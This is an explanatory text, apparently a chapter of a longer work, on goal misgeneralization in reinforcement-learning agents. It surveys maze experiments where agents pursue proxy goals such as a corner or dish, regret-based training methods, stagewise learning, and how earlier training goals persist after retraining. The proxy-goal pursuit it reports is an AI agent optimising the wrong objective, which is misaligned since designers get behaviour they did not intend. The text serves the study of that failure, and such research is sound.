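Their three games all use a 13 by 13 grid in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The mouse starts on a random open square, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. The agent receives a stack of grids of ones and zeros instead of a coloured picture, such as one grid for the walls, one for the mouse and one for the cheese, so no object can vanish as the yellow line did when the game shrank its images.

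| | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a dish | Keys and chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded event | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the cheese | Opening a chest |
| Ordinary levels | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese and dish on the same square | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Distinguishing levels | Cheese anywhere | Cheese and dish placed separately | 10 keys, 3 chests |
| Proxy goal | Reaching the corner | Reaching the dish | Collecting keys as well as opening chests |
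| Training steps | 200 million | 200 million | 400 million |

The division into ordinary and distinguishing levels is approximate. For example, in about 7% of the mazes where the cheese can be placed anywhere, walls separate the mouse from the cheese, so the agent can't learn anything about either goal.

The researchers trained the agents with PPO and a network based on the one Langosco and colleagues used. Under ordinary random sampling, which the researchers call domain randomization, every new batch of levels contains distinguishing levels with probability α. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the trained agents only on distinguishing levels.

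The researchers also checked that low scores reflected a misplaced goal. Agents did well in ordinary levels if they had trained on some. In distinguishing levels, the agents that missed the reward reached the corner or the dish more often, or carried more keys.

### The thresholds under random sampling

With random sampling, agents in the corner mazes and the keys-and-chests game pursued the wrong goal until α reached about 10%. In the dish mazes, about 1% was enough.

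Even a 1% share is a large number of levels. Each round of training runs 256 mazes in parallel for 128 steps, so 200 million steps make about 6,100 rounds and at least 1.5 million mazes. At α = 1%, the mouse experiences more than 15,000 mazes in which the cheese can be anywhere, and it still learns to go to the corner.

The difference between corner and dish may arise because the corner agent has more to learn from the distinguishing levels. In ordinary dish mazes, the cheese and the dish can be anywhere, so the agent must already learn to find its way to any square. To switch from the dish to the cheese, it only has to rely on a different grid in its input. In ordinary corner mazes, the agent needs only the routes to one corner, so the rare distinguishing levels would have to teach it both to pursue the cheese and to reach it anywhere in the maze.

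The salience of the cue also matters. The researchers had encoded the dish in six identical grids and the cheese in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When they encoded the dish in a single grid, random sampling produced agents that were fairly robust even at small values of α. Additional grids made the agents much more likely to go for the dish, although it predicted the reward exactly as well as before. The 1% threshold therefore depends partly on how many grids encode the dish.

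In the game with keys and chests, the threshold is probably high because C is small. The discount factor is again 0.999, so detours for surplus keys reduce the return only slightly. As in the example with C = 0.1, distinguishing levels must then be common before the loss becomes noticeable.

In CoinRun, a 2% share of distinguishing levels was enough, and smaller shares might also have worked, but Langosco and colleagues did not test them. Agents trained for 200 million steps in both CoinRun and the corner mazes, so the number of training steps does not explain the difference between them. The time limit may be part of the explanation, since a CoinRun agent spends far more steps on levels where it gets stuck at the wall than on other levels, whereas each gridworld maze in a batch apparently gets the same 128 steps, so a share α of the levels supplies only a share α of the experience. CoinRun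 agents also need to learn less, because many of the randomly placed coins are close to the route they already take.

### Longer training

If α is too low, a designer can train the agent for longer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the dish mazes, using random sampling for up to 1.5 billion steps with three seeds. At α = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped going for the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower values of α, the extra training brought diminishing returns.

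These results are easier to interpret if we estimate how many distinguishing levels the agents had seen, again counting 256 levels per round.

| α | Training steps | Distinguishing levels seen | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | About 16,000 | Goes to the cheese |
| 0.1% | 200 million | About 1,600 | Misgeneralizes |
| 0.1% | 1.5 billion | About 12,000 | Has gradually improved |
| 0.01% | 1.5 billion | About 1,200 | Little improvement |

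In this game, the total number of distinguishing levels may matter more than their share. Agents that had seen more than 10,000 of them had fully or largely learned to pursue the cheese, while those that had seen fewer than 2,000 had not. Four rough comparisons can't establish this, but if it is right, halving α would roughly double the training needed, and the designer could hardly tell from the training curve that training was unfinished.

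### Judging a policy by its worst levels

A more direct remedy is to stop averaging over all levels. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the policy's return. If the cheese is 20 steps away, the best return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that stays in the corner gets 0, so its regret is 0.98. In a maze where walls enclose the cheese, no mouse can reach it, so the best return is 0 and the regret is also 0.

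In the minimax expected regret objective, a hypothetical adversary sees the policy and chooses the mixture of levels with the highest average regret. The goal of training is to find the policy that minimizes this worst-case regret. By Theorem 2, a policy within ε of this minimum also comes within ε of the best average return on any distribution over the same levels.

If a policy can see which level it is in, some policy acts optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level. With a tolerance of 0.02, this rules out the mouse, whose regret is 0.98 in one maze, even if that maze makes up one in a billion of the training levels.

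This proof uses neither α nor the proxy goal, so the guarantee covers lost competence as well as misplaced goals. But the guarantee is strong mainly because it assumes successful training, in which the adversary finds the worst levels and the agent then learns to handle them. In practice, either step can fail.

The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two mazes look the same at the start but have the cheese on opposite sides, out of sight. No policy can be optimal in both, so some regret always remains. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how training can stagnate at such a limit, because the adversary then offers only levels where the agent can't reduce its regret, even though the agent could still improve in others. The paper proposes a refined objective to deal with this.

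Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that looked only for levels with low returns, and it did worse. In the corner mazes, it filled about 80% of its collection with unsolvable levels for most values of α, whereas random sampling produces only about 18% when the cheese is in the corner. Agents trained with this adversary did badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from.

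### Replaying and editing levels

In practice, the adversary is a program that keeps a collection of levels (up to 4,096 in this study) and updates it during training. The researchers compared two methods for doing this.

Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) alternates between searching and training. In a search round, it draws new levels from the ordinary training distribution, lets the agent play them and estimates its regret on each, without updating the agent. It keeps the levels with the highest estimates. In a training round, it trains the agent on levels it has kept, favouring those with high estimated regret. The experiments used about two search rounds for every training round. The agents trained on as many steps as under random sampling, but the search lengthened a run in the mazes from 40 minutes to about 80.

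ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a third step. After each training round, it makes 12 small random changes to the levels the agent has just played and estimates the regret on the resulting levels. In the main experiments, these changes could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but not move the cheese. ACCEL could therefore turn one maze with cheese in an unusual place into many similar mazes, but it could not create the first such maze.

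At α = 0.00001, two search rounds for each of 6,100 training rounds would cover about three million levels and find about 30 distinguishing ones. PLR can only repeat these 30, and an agent might learn them individually without learning to look for cheese, whereas ACCEL can generate variations of each one.

Both methods need an estimate of regret, which the researchers calculated in two ways. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average. The exact estimate uses the best possible return, computed from the map. For cheese, this requires only the shortest path. For keys and chests, the program compares 21,600 orders of collecting them, which is feasible only because the game is so small.

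Both methods selected distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would, except in the keys-and-chests game under the practical estimate. The extra distinguishing levels were usually enough to change the agent's goal. In the corner mazes, where random sampling needed an α of about 10%, every combination of method and estimate worked at α = 1%, and some worked at lower values. The most capable combination, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three games at every positive α, down to 0.00001. PLR with the practical estimate was the least robust overall.

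As α fell, the adversaries found fewer distinguishing levels to select, and every combination except ACCEL with exact regret eventually reached a threshold below which it failed. At α = 0, PLR had no distinguishing levels to replay. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese worked even at α = 0, but its designer had in effect supplied the missing levels through those edits.

An agent can also do well on average but fail in particular cases. The researchers took one agent from each training set-up for the corner mazes and tested it in a single maze, moving the cheese to 122 different places. Agents trained with higher α or better adversaries found the cheese in more of these places, but some still failed to find it in certain places.

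Another experiment limited both how often the cheese moved and how far, a combination that neither CoinRun study had tested. In the distinguishing levels, the cheese was always within a set distance of the corner, while in the test mazes it could be anywhere. Agents trained on randomly sampled levels got low returns at every distance tested. The adversaries still selected distinguishing levels more often than random sampling did, and in some cases the agents trained on those selections learned to find cheese throughout the maze. A few examples near the corner can therefore teach an agent to pursue cheese more generally, if it trains on them often enough.

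### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than random sampling. The practical estimate is positive only if the agent has done better in the same level before. Suppose an agent always opens exactly one of the three chests in a level. Its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is nearly 2. In an ordinary level with ten chests, the agent may sometimes open three and sometimes two, which makes the estimate positive, so the adversary selects the ordinary level over the first one.

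An agent is especially unlikely to get a high return by luck in this game's distinguishing levels because chests are so scarce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility then became a disadvantage, since it followed the wrong estimates even further than PLR did. ACCEL worked well with exact regret, which points to the estimates as the cause.

This failure is worrying because it is most likely when the agent's habit of pursuing the proxy goal is strongest. An agent that always goes for the proxy goal never discovers the higher return it could get, so its estimated regret stays low. Random variation in the agent's moves helps in a small maze, where it may stumble on the cheese, but would help much less in a task that requires a long sequence of correct steps. The researchers suggest training a separate agent to find out how much return is possible, or using a critic's predictions.

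### What regret-based training takes for granted

The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal or label the distinguishing levels, but the training program must be able to generate such levels or reach them by editing. If every accessible level has the cheese in the corner, an adversary cannot find a distinguishing one. For that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as an agent that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

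The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. This is easy to guarantee for the cheese task, but reward functions are often least reliable in unusual situations, which their designers may not have considered. If a rare level wrongly rewards a harmful action, an agent that avoids the action will have high regret on that level. An adversary that picks high-regret levels will then select that level more often and train the agent to take the harmful action. Under random sampling, the same error might have been too rare to matter. ACE, the method that Armstrong and colleagues tried on CoinRun, avoids this problem by asking a person which reward was meant.

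### From the corner to the cheese

The thresholds describe agents at the end of training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed agents through training in a simpler version of the corner maze, with 11 by 11 open squares and no inner walls. This maze has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate a policy's regret exactly. They trained the agents with a basic policy gradient method without a critic.

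Their training distributions contained far more distinguishing levels. In their main comparisons, the cheese was in a random place in 40% to 70% of levels and in the top-left corner in the rest. The agents typically went through three stages, with long plateaus and fairly sudden transitions:

- The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- The mouse heads for the top-left corner, but goes through the cheese if it lies on the way.
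- The mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese.

In the corner stage, the mouse reaches randomly placed cheese only if the cheese is above the mouse, to its left, or both. By a simple count, this is true of about 29% of possible positions. With random cheese in 60% of levels, the mouse would reach the cheese in about 58% of training levels. Training stayed on this plateau for a long time even though the mouse was missing more than 40% of its rewards.

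This supports an earlier conjecture that the agent Mini and colleagues studied may have learned to go to the corner first and to the cheese only later. But the evidence is indirect, because the smaller maze has no walls, the training method is different, and its agents eventually lost their visible preference for the corner, while the older agent kept it. The corner stage also differs from misgeneralization caused by rare levels. Agents lose a great deal of reward by going to the corner here, so it is not a proxy goal, and further training removes the behavior.

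Agents do not always go through the corner stage either. The researchers trained 14 or 15 agents for each of 12 combinations of cheese placement and discount factor. With random cheese in 60% or 70% of levels and a discount factor of 0.99, the agents went straight from wandering up and left to pursuing the cheese. The corner stage began sooner with a lower discount factor, presumably because the reward from slow routes is then discounted more heavily. According to the researchers' fitted formula, with a discount factor of 0.98 the corner stage starts at about 850 updates when 40% of levels have random cheese and about 990 when 60% do. More variety in cheese placement thus seems to make heading for the corner less useful as an intermediate step, until agents skip it.

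### Why the simpler policy comes first

Elliott and colleagues explain the stages with singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. They analyse an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as experience accumulates. After n episodes, it favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

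F = n × G + λ × log n

where G is the policy's average regret and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. A policy with a low λ is simple in the sense that many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well. The regret term grows faster with n than the complexity term, so the learner starts with simple policies and accepts more complex ones only when enough experience has accumulated.

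A simple policy with higher regret remains the favourite as long as

n × (G_simple − G_complex) < (λ_complex − λ_simple) × log n

The researchers estimated λ at several points in the training of 25 agents. The average estimate was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the corner stage and 329 once the mouse pursued the cheese. The difference between the last two is about 203. If heading for the corner gives 0.4 more regret per episode than pursuing the cheese, the ideal learner would switch to the cheese after about 4,200 episodes. If distinguishing levels were 100 times rarer, so that the difference in regret was 0.004, the switch would take about 680,000 episodes.

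The left side of the inequality is the total reward that the simple policy has lost so far, which is roughly the number of distinguishing levels times the reward lost in each. The theory therefore fits the pattern in the dish mazes, where the number of distinguishing levels seemed to matter more than their share. Dividing both sides by n also gives a possible interpretation of the tolerance in Theorem 1 as the complexity difference times (log n)/n, which would shrink as training continued.

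The numbers should not be taken literally. For 1.5 million episodes and the same complexity difference, the formula gives a tolerance of about 0.002, so it should be enough for about 0.2% of levels to be distinguishing. In the corner mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training with random sampling needed about 10%. The inner walls probably make cheese-seeking more complex there, but the complexity difference would have to be about 50 times as large to explain the gap on its own. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how the ideal learner relates to training by gradient steps.

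Their measurements gauge simplicity independently of which goal the agent ends up pursuing, which the experiments with keys and shields did not do. The estimates of λ rose sharply at each transition, as the theory predicts. This is weaker evidence that simplicity caused the order of the stages, because heading up and left also earned reward more often than any other fixed direction. An agent could learn to head that way first for that reason alone.

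It is also unclear what happens below the thresholds. An agent that goes to the corner at α = 1% may be slow to leave the corner stage, like the dish agents that improved after 200 million steps, or it may never leave in any realistic amount of training. The stage comparisons don't show which is right, because their agents had at least 40 times as many distinguishing levels.

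## Training on one goal and then another

Almost all the agents discussed so far trained for a single reward from start to finish. Designers also retrain agents on new tasks, and an agent's old goals may affect what it learns next. Brown and Young tested this by training maze agents to reach one object, retraining copies of them to reach another, and then letting them choose between pairs of objects.

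Each cell of the 8 by 8 mazes has a 20% chance of being a wall, and the program discards mazes with unreachable open cells. The rewarded object is a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible goals. The goal stays the same throughout a training stage of 3 million steps. An agent training on red crosses therefore always finds the colour and the shape together, so it can earn full reward by following either one.

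The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 goals. They then made eight copies of each agent and retrained each copy on a different one of the eight red or black goals. They left out blue goals in this second stage because red and blue each fill one colour channel of the image, so blue should give the same results as red. This makes 12 + 96 = 108 agents. Of the 96 retrained agents, 8 were retrained on their old goal, 40 on a goal that shared either its colour or its shape, and 48 on a goal that shared neither.

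Another 190 agents trained in a maze that also contained a distractor, an object that gives no reward. All 298 agents then took the choice test with 276 pairs of objects, for a total of about 8 million episodes. The test objects included one colour, green, and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, that were never part of a training goal.

### One score per object

To summarise an agent's choices, Brown and Young used Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Each object gets a score E, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that the agent reaches object A rather than object B:

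P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_A − E_B)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives a probability of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Since an agent may reach neither object, the researchers treated "no object" as another competitor and set its score to zero. Agents typically did not pursue most of the objects, so average scores were negative.

Such scores fit only if an agent's choices are consistent. Suppose an agent picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. The scores then imply that it picks A over C 88% of the time. If it preferred C to A instead, no set of scores could reproduce all three choices.

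The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs, and the scores then predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the remaining pairs (the figure of about 90% given earlier). Guessing would be right half the time. The 89.73% excludes pairs in which the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

Brown and Young therefore call these preferences coherent. But the result doesn't show how an agent chooses, because an agent that moved towards the reddest patch in the image would also have consistent scores.

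### Which features count most

The researchers measured how much an agent valued a single feature, such as red, by averaging the scores of all objects with that feature. The agent trained on red diamonds mainly followed the colour, but the one trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. Red was an equally reliable cue for both agents, so its influence seems to have depended on the shape it was paired with.

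The 12 agents with one training stage followed shape more than colour on average. Among them, the cross was the most salient feature and black had the lowest average score. Low salience may not fully explain black's score, because the maze walls are also black. This makes colour a poor guide to a black goal, so shape is a more reliable cue for agents trained on one.

There is one agent for each of the 12 goals, so the average for each shape comes from only three agents and the average for each colour from only four. Chance may account for some of the differences.

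### What a second goal leaves in place

One agent was trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses. After the second stage it valued crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, even though it had not seen a blue diamond for 3 million steps. An agent trained only on red crosses did not have these preferences as strongly.

To check that this was not peculiar to one agent, the researchers compared agents whose training differed in only one feature of the first goal. For example, they compared agents first trained on a blue object with agents first trained on an object of the same shape in another colour. Agents valued a feature from their first goal much more than the comparison agents did, whether or not their first and second goals shared another feature.

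A likely reason is that nothing in the second stage trains the agent out of its old preference. When a maze contains only a red cross, an agent that would also run to a blue diamond loses no reward. The network could still have lost the old preference by accident as its weights changed to suit the new task, but evidently it mostly did not.

Agents trained on more features pursued more objects. An agent retrained for a new goal may therefore pursue both the new goal and the old one.

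### What a shared feature holds back

The outcome was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before. But it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses, even though both had trained on them for 3 million steps.

The averages over all the retrained agents showed the same pattern. A feature shared by both goals gained value, and the second goal's new feature gained much less value than when the goals had nothing in common.

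The training curves suggest why. An agent's reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. Sometimes it did not drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. For example, an agent that runs to red objects reaches red crosses from the start of the second stage. The critic soon predicts this success accurately, so the advantages are close to zero, PPO changes the policy very little, and the agent can go on ignoring the shape.

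The order of the goals matters if they share a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less when they were part of the second goal than when they were part of the first. When the goals had no feature in common, the researchers saw no strong effect of order.

### A model with ten numbers

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training goals alone. Their method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers. They took inspiration from psychological models of learning, in particular the Rescorla–Wagner rule for conditioning in animals.

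The model describes an object by a list φ with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. For a red cross, the entries for red and cross are 1 and the rest are 0. The learned value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where w is the list of ten numbers that training changes and S is a 10 by 10 table, the saliency matrix. If S is the identity matrix (1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere), w simply lists the value of each feature, and an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Larger numbers on the diagonal make some features quicker to gain value. Numbers off the diagonal allow training on one feature to change the value of another. This v is not the critic's V(s).

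In a maze with only the goal object, the model gives the agent a probability of reaching it of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

Simulated training changes w so as to increase

J = p + τ × h(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The entropy term h(p) is largest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. It stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect, and the constant τ sets the strength of this effect.

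We can find the direction of training in three steps. When p rises slightly, J changes at the rate 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p). Since (1 − p)/p equals e^(−v), this is the same as 1 − τv. When v rises, p changes at the rate p(1 − p). And v rises fastest when w moves in the direction Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying these together gives the gradient:

∇J = (1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

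The factor p(1 − p) is never exactly zero, so training stops only when 1 − τv = 0, which means v = 1/τ. Since w always moves in the direction Sᵀφ, we can also calculate where it ends up:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ

The shortfall, 1/τ − v_old, is how far the goal's value is below 1/τ when the stage begins. Training makes up this shortfall and divides it between the goal's features. Many settings of w give the goal a value of 1/τ, and training moves w to the nearest one. This move is a projection, and a second stage of training is a second projection that starts from the result of the first.

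### A red diamond, then a red cross

The best-fitting τ was 0.698, so each goal ends its stage with a value of 1/0.698 = 1.43. This corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal. If S is the identity matrix and every feature starts at zero, the colour and the shape share any shortfall equally.

If an agent first trains on red diamonds, the shortfall is 1.43, so red and diamond each gain 0.72. If it then trains on red crosses, the shortfall is only 0.72, because a red cross already has a value of 0.72 for being red. Red and cross each gain 0.36, which leaves red at 1.07, cross at 0.36 and diamond unchanged at 0.72.

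| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

This simple case reproduces the main findings. Diamond keeps its value through the second stage, red gains value, and cross gets half the value it would have had without the earlier training. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of diamond and cross. In the last row the goals have nothing in common, so each stage adds its full value (blue also ends at 0.72) and the order makes no difference.

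The effect on the cross is larger with the fitted numbers. Brown and Young published the fitted S and a starting value of −0.372 for each number in w, so an untrained agent slightly avoids all objects. With these values in the formula, cross ends at 1.63 after training on red crosses alone, but only 0.28 after training on red diamonds and then red crosses. In the reverse order, it ends at 1.30. When an agent has a choice between a cross and a diamond of the same colour and reaches one of them, the model predicts that it will reach the cross 39% of the time if it trained on the diamond first, and 73% if it trained on the cross first.

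### Salience and confusion in the fitted table

The diagonal entries of the product SSᵀ act as learning rates and give the salience of each feature. Among the features of the training goals, the cross has the highest entry at 8.9, followed by the ring and the plus sign at 6.1 each, blue at 4.8, red at 4.5, the diamond at 3.5 and black at 1.6. Shapes are therefore more salient than colours on average, but red and blue are both more salient than the diamond. This helps to explain why the agent trained on red diamonds followed the colour.

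The other entries show which features the agents confuse. The entry for diamond and circle is +1.3, so training on diamonds should also raise the value of circles, which no agent saw in training. The two shapes may look alike at 16 by 16 pixels. The entry for cross and ring is −1.5, so training on crosses should make rings less attractive.

This order may be specific to these agents and mazes, since most of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a yellow line chose the yellow gem over the red line.

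### Adding a distractor

In a maze with a single object, the goal's colour and shape always lead to the same place, but a distractor can separate them. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red diamond, an agent that heads for anything red will sometimes waste moves on the diamond, and every move incurs a penalty of 0.1.

In the model, the agent now has three options, the goal, the distractor and neither. Let p_g and p_d be the probabilities that it ends up at the goal and at the distractor. Apart from a common factor, and with S as the identity matrix, each training step changes w by

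(1 − p_g) × φ_goal − p_d × φ_distractor

If all values start at zero, each option has a probability of 1/3. Cross then gains 2/3 and diamond loses 1/3. Red gains 2/3 from the goal but loses 1/3 from the distractor, for a net gain of 1/3. Cross therefore gains value twice as fast as red, although training without the distractor would have raised both equally.

A distractor should also weaken an old goal. If every maze in the second stage contains a red diamond as a distractor, the same formula gives the agent that trained on red diamonds a first-step change of −0.58 for diamond, +0.72 for cross and only +0.14 for red. The agent begins to unlearn its preference for diamonds and learn the new shape, because following the old preference now earns less reward.

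The results for agents trained with distractors give some support to this part of the model. When the researchers fitted the model only to agents trained without distractors, it predicted these results nearly as well as when they fitted it to all the agents.

### How well the model predicts

The researchers compared the predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies in each pair. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse. They also tested simpler versions of the model. For comparison, they fitted values directly to each agent's choices, which gives the lowest error that such models could reach.

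| Version | Error over all 298 agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Order of the stages ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Combinations of features added, no confusion between features | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| No confusion between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Only the last stage counts | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities for all outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 |
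| Best feature values for each agent | 0.125 | – |
| Best object values for each agent | 0.092 | – |

The full model has only 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, 55 of them in S. It achieves 89% of the possible improvement from equal probabilities to the best feature values, but its predicted probabilities still differ from the observed ones by about 20 percentage points in a typical pair. The model correctly predicts which object an agent prefers in 88% of the clear-cut cases, or 79% without the episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

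The transfer to two-stage agents is the more demanding test, because the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one training stage and it had no data on what happens when one goal follows another. Its error was 0.185, about half the error from assigning equal probabilities.

### How much the order matters

Brown and Young conclude that the values of these agents are path dependent. This could mean that an agent's whole history matters and not just its last stage, or that the order of the stages matters. The evidence that the whole history matters is much stronger. Over all 298 agents, ignoring the earlier stage raises the error from 0.151 to 0.204, while ignoring only the order raises it to 0.153. When the researchers held out a quarter of the training sequences at a time, the error was 0.153 with the order and 0.155 without it, each with a standard error of about 0.003.

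So someone who knew which goals an agent had trained on, but not the order, could predict its preferences almost as well as someone who knew both. The researchers acknowledge that the order explains only a small part of the variation, and that their model may not yet fully capture its effects.

But an average over all the agents also understates how much the order of training can matter, because it includes agents with only one training stage. Among the 96 agents retrained without distractors, only the 40 whose goals shared exactly one feature should show an effect of order. For those agents the effect can be considerable, as the change from 39% to 73% in the calculation above suggests.

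Fitting the version without order to all the agents can also hide its errors, because S can adjust to compensate for them. This can't happen in the transfer test. The two versions make the same predictions when there is only one stage, so their fitted values should be nearly the same, and they should differ only in how they combine two stages. In this test, ignoring the order raises the error from 0.185 to 0.202, while counting only the last stage raises it much more, to 0.264.

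Order can also matter in language models, though not necessarily in the same direction. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) copied a partly trained language model and gave each copy a different kind of text at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They then trained all the copies in the same way to follow instructions. After this training, a copy that had finished pretraining on text about safety refused no more harmful requests than one that had finished on ordinary web text. The researchers next trained both on the same examples of preferred and rejected answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and by 24.0 in the safety copy.

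To isolate the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same web text and safety text, but in opposite orders. The safety text protected the refusals only if it came last. In the mazes, however, the earlier goal had the advantage when two goals shared a feature. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results suggest that earlier training doesn't always have the greater influence.

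### Gradient starvation

Brown and Young compare the weak learning of a new feature with gradient starvation, an effect known from image classifiers. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where one feature occurs in every example of a class and another occurs in only some. The network learns the common feature first, which slows its learning of the rarer one.

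Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) explain how this happens in *Gradient Starvation*. With the usual training objective for classifiers, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. This factor falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once a network can use one feature to classify an example correctly with high confidence, that example does almost nothing to help it learn another feature.

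Their simplest demonstration uses two classes of points in a plane. When a straight line can't quite separate the classes, the network uses both coordinates and learns a curved boundary. The researchers then shift the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone is enough to separate them. The network now uses only that coordinate, and neither longer training nor a different optimisation method changes this. They also prove, for a simplified kind of network, that strengthening one feature reduces the network's response to the weaker one.

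The latent policy gradient model has the same structure. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − τv, which shrinks as the object's total value approaches 1/τ, whichever feature the value comes from. In the maze experiments, though, the dominant feature gets its advantage from an earlier stage of training. PPO's objective also differs from a classifier's, so the proof does not directly apply.

### Loss of plasticity

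The researchers also mention loss of plasticity as a possible link. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, use this term for a network's declining ability to learn after long training, as distinct from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network does badly on old examples. In one experiment, PPO controlled a simulated ant that had to run forwards while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The ant did well until the first change, then kept getting worse because PPO could no longer adapt to the new floors.

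Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found similar losses when they trained PPO agents in rounds, with 100 new gridworld levels in each. Agents that kept their weights from earlier rounds ended up worse than agents that started each round with fresh weights, even though the new levels came from the same distribution as the old ones.

Gradient starvation is a better explanation than general loss of plasticity for why a shared feature holds back a new one. Gradient starvation depends on whether an old feature already leads the agent to the new goal. Loss of plasticity should weaken the learning of any second goal, so it doesn't explain why crosses gained less value specifically when the first goal had the same colour. The agents in this comparison had all trained for 3 million steps before the second stage, so they should have lost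 about the same amount of plasticity.

Loss of plasticity may still have affected all the retrained agents to some degree. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with a method that preserves plasticity. Juliani and Ash had success with methods that pull the weights back towards their starting values. If the agents then learned to value crosses fully but still ran to red objects, loss of plasticity would be the better explanation. But pulling the weights back might also erase what the agents had learned about red, so the researchers would have to measure how strongly the agents value both crosses and red objects.

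### One network, one algorithm, two stages

Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm, one family of mazes and at most two training stages, and they trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that testing many similar sequences of goals partly makes up for using one seed, which is reasonable for findings that hold on average over dozens of agents. But the 96 retrained agents are copies of only 12 original ones. If an original agent happened to learn an unusual preference, all eight of its copies started with it. The results for individual agents, such as the one trained on red diamonds and then red crosses, need to be repeated with other seeds.

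The model also loses some accuracy by assuming that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Fitting a separate value for each of the 24 objects lowered the error from 0.125 to 0.092, although this takes more than twice as many parameters and some of the gain may come from fitting noise. In the version without confusion between features, adding combinations of features, such as "red and cross", reduced the error from 0.177 to 0.161. The researchers did not try this in the full model, where it might also help.

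Each stage in these experiments lasted 3 million steps. In the model, training has no further effect once the goal's value reaches 1/τ, so an agent that ignores crosses at that point should ignore them forever. Brown and Young mention that far longer training might make both salience and old values less important, as happens with some shortcuts in other networks. Extending the second stage to, say, 30 million steps and repeating the choice tests along the way would show whether the agents eventually learn the new feature or lose the old ones.

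## Conditioning theory: how cues share the credit for reward

Research on conditioning, in which animals learn that one event signals another, inspired Brown and Young's model. In Pavlovian conditioning, a cue such as a tone comes shortly before something that matters to the animal, such as food or a shock, and the animal starts to respond to the cue. The food or shock comes regardless of what the animal does. Pearce and Bouton (2001) explain in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* that psychologists favour this design partly because they can control every trial. When an animal must press a lever for food, by contrast, its behaviour determines when the food arrives.

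### Blocking

Leon Kamin studied competing cues at McMaster University in the 1960s. Kamin, in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, describes experiments with rats that had learned to press a bar for food. Four times in each daily session, a light, a noise or both came on for three minutes and ended with a brief shock. Rats that had learned to expect the shock pressed the bar less. Kamin measured this with the ratio

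B / (A + B)

where B is the number of presses during the cue and A the number in the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.5 means that the cue had no effect, and a ratio near 0 means that the rat almost stopped pressing.

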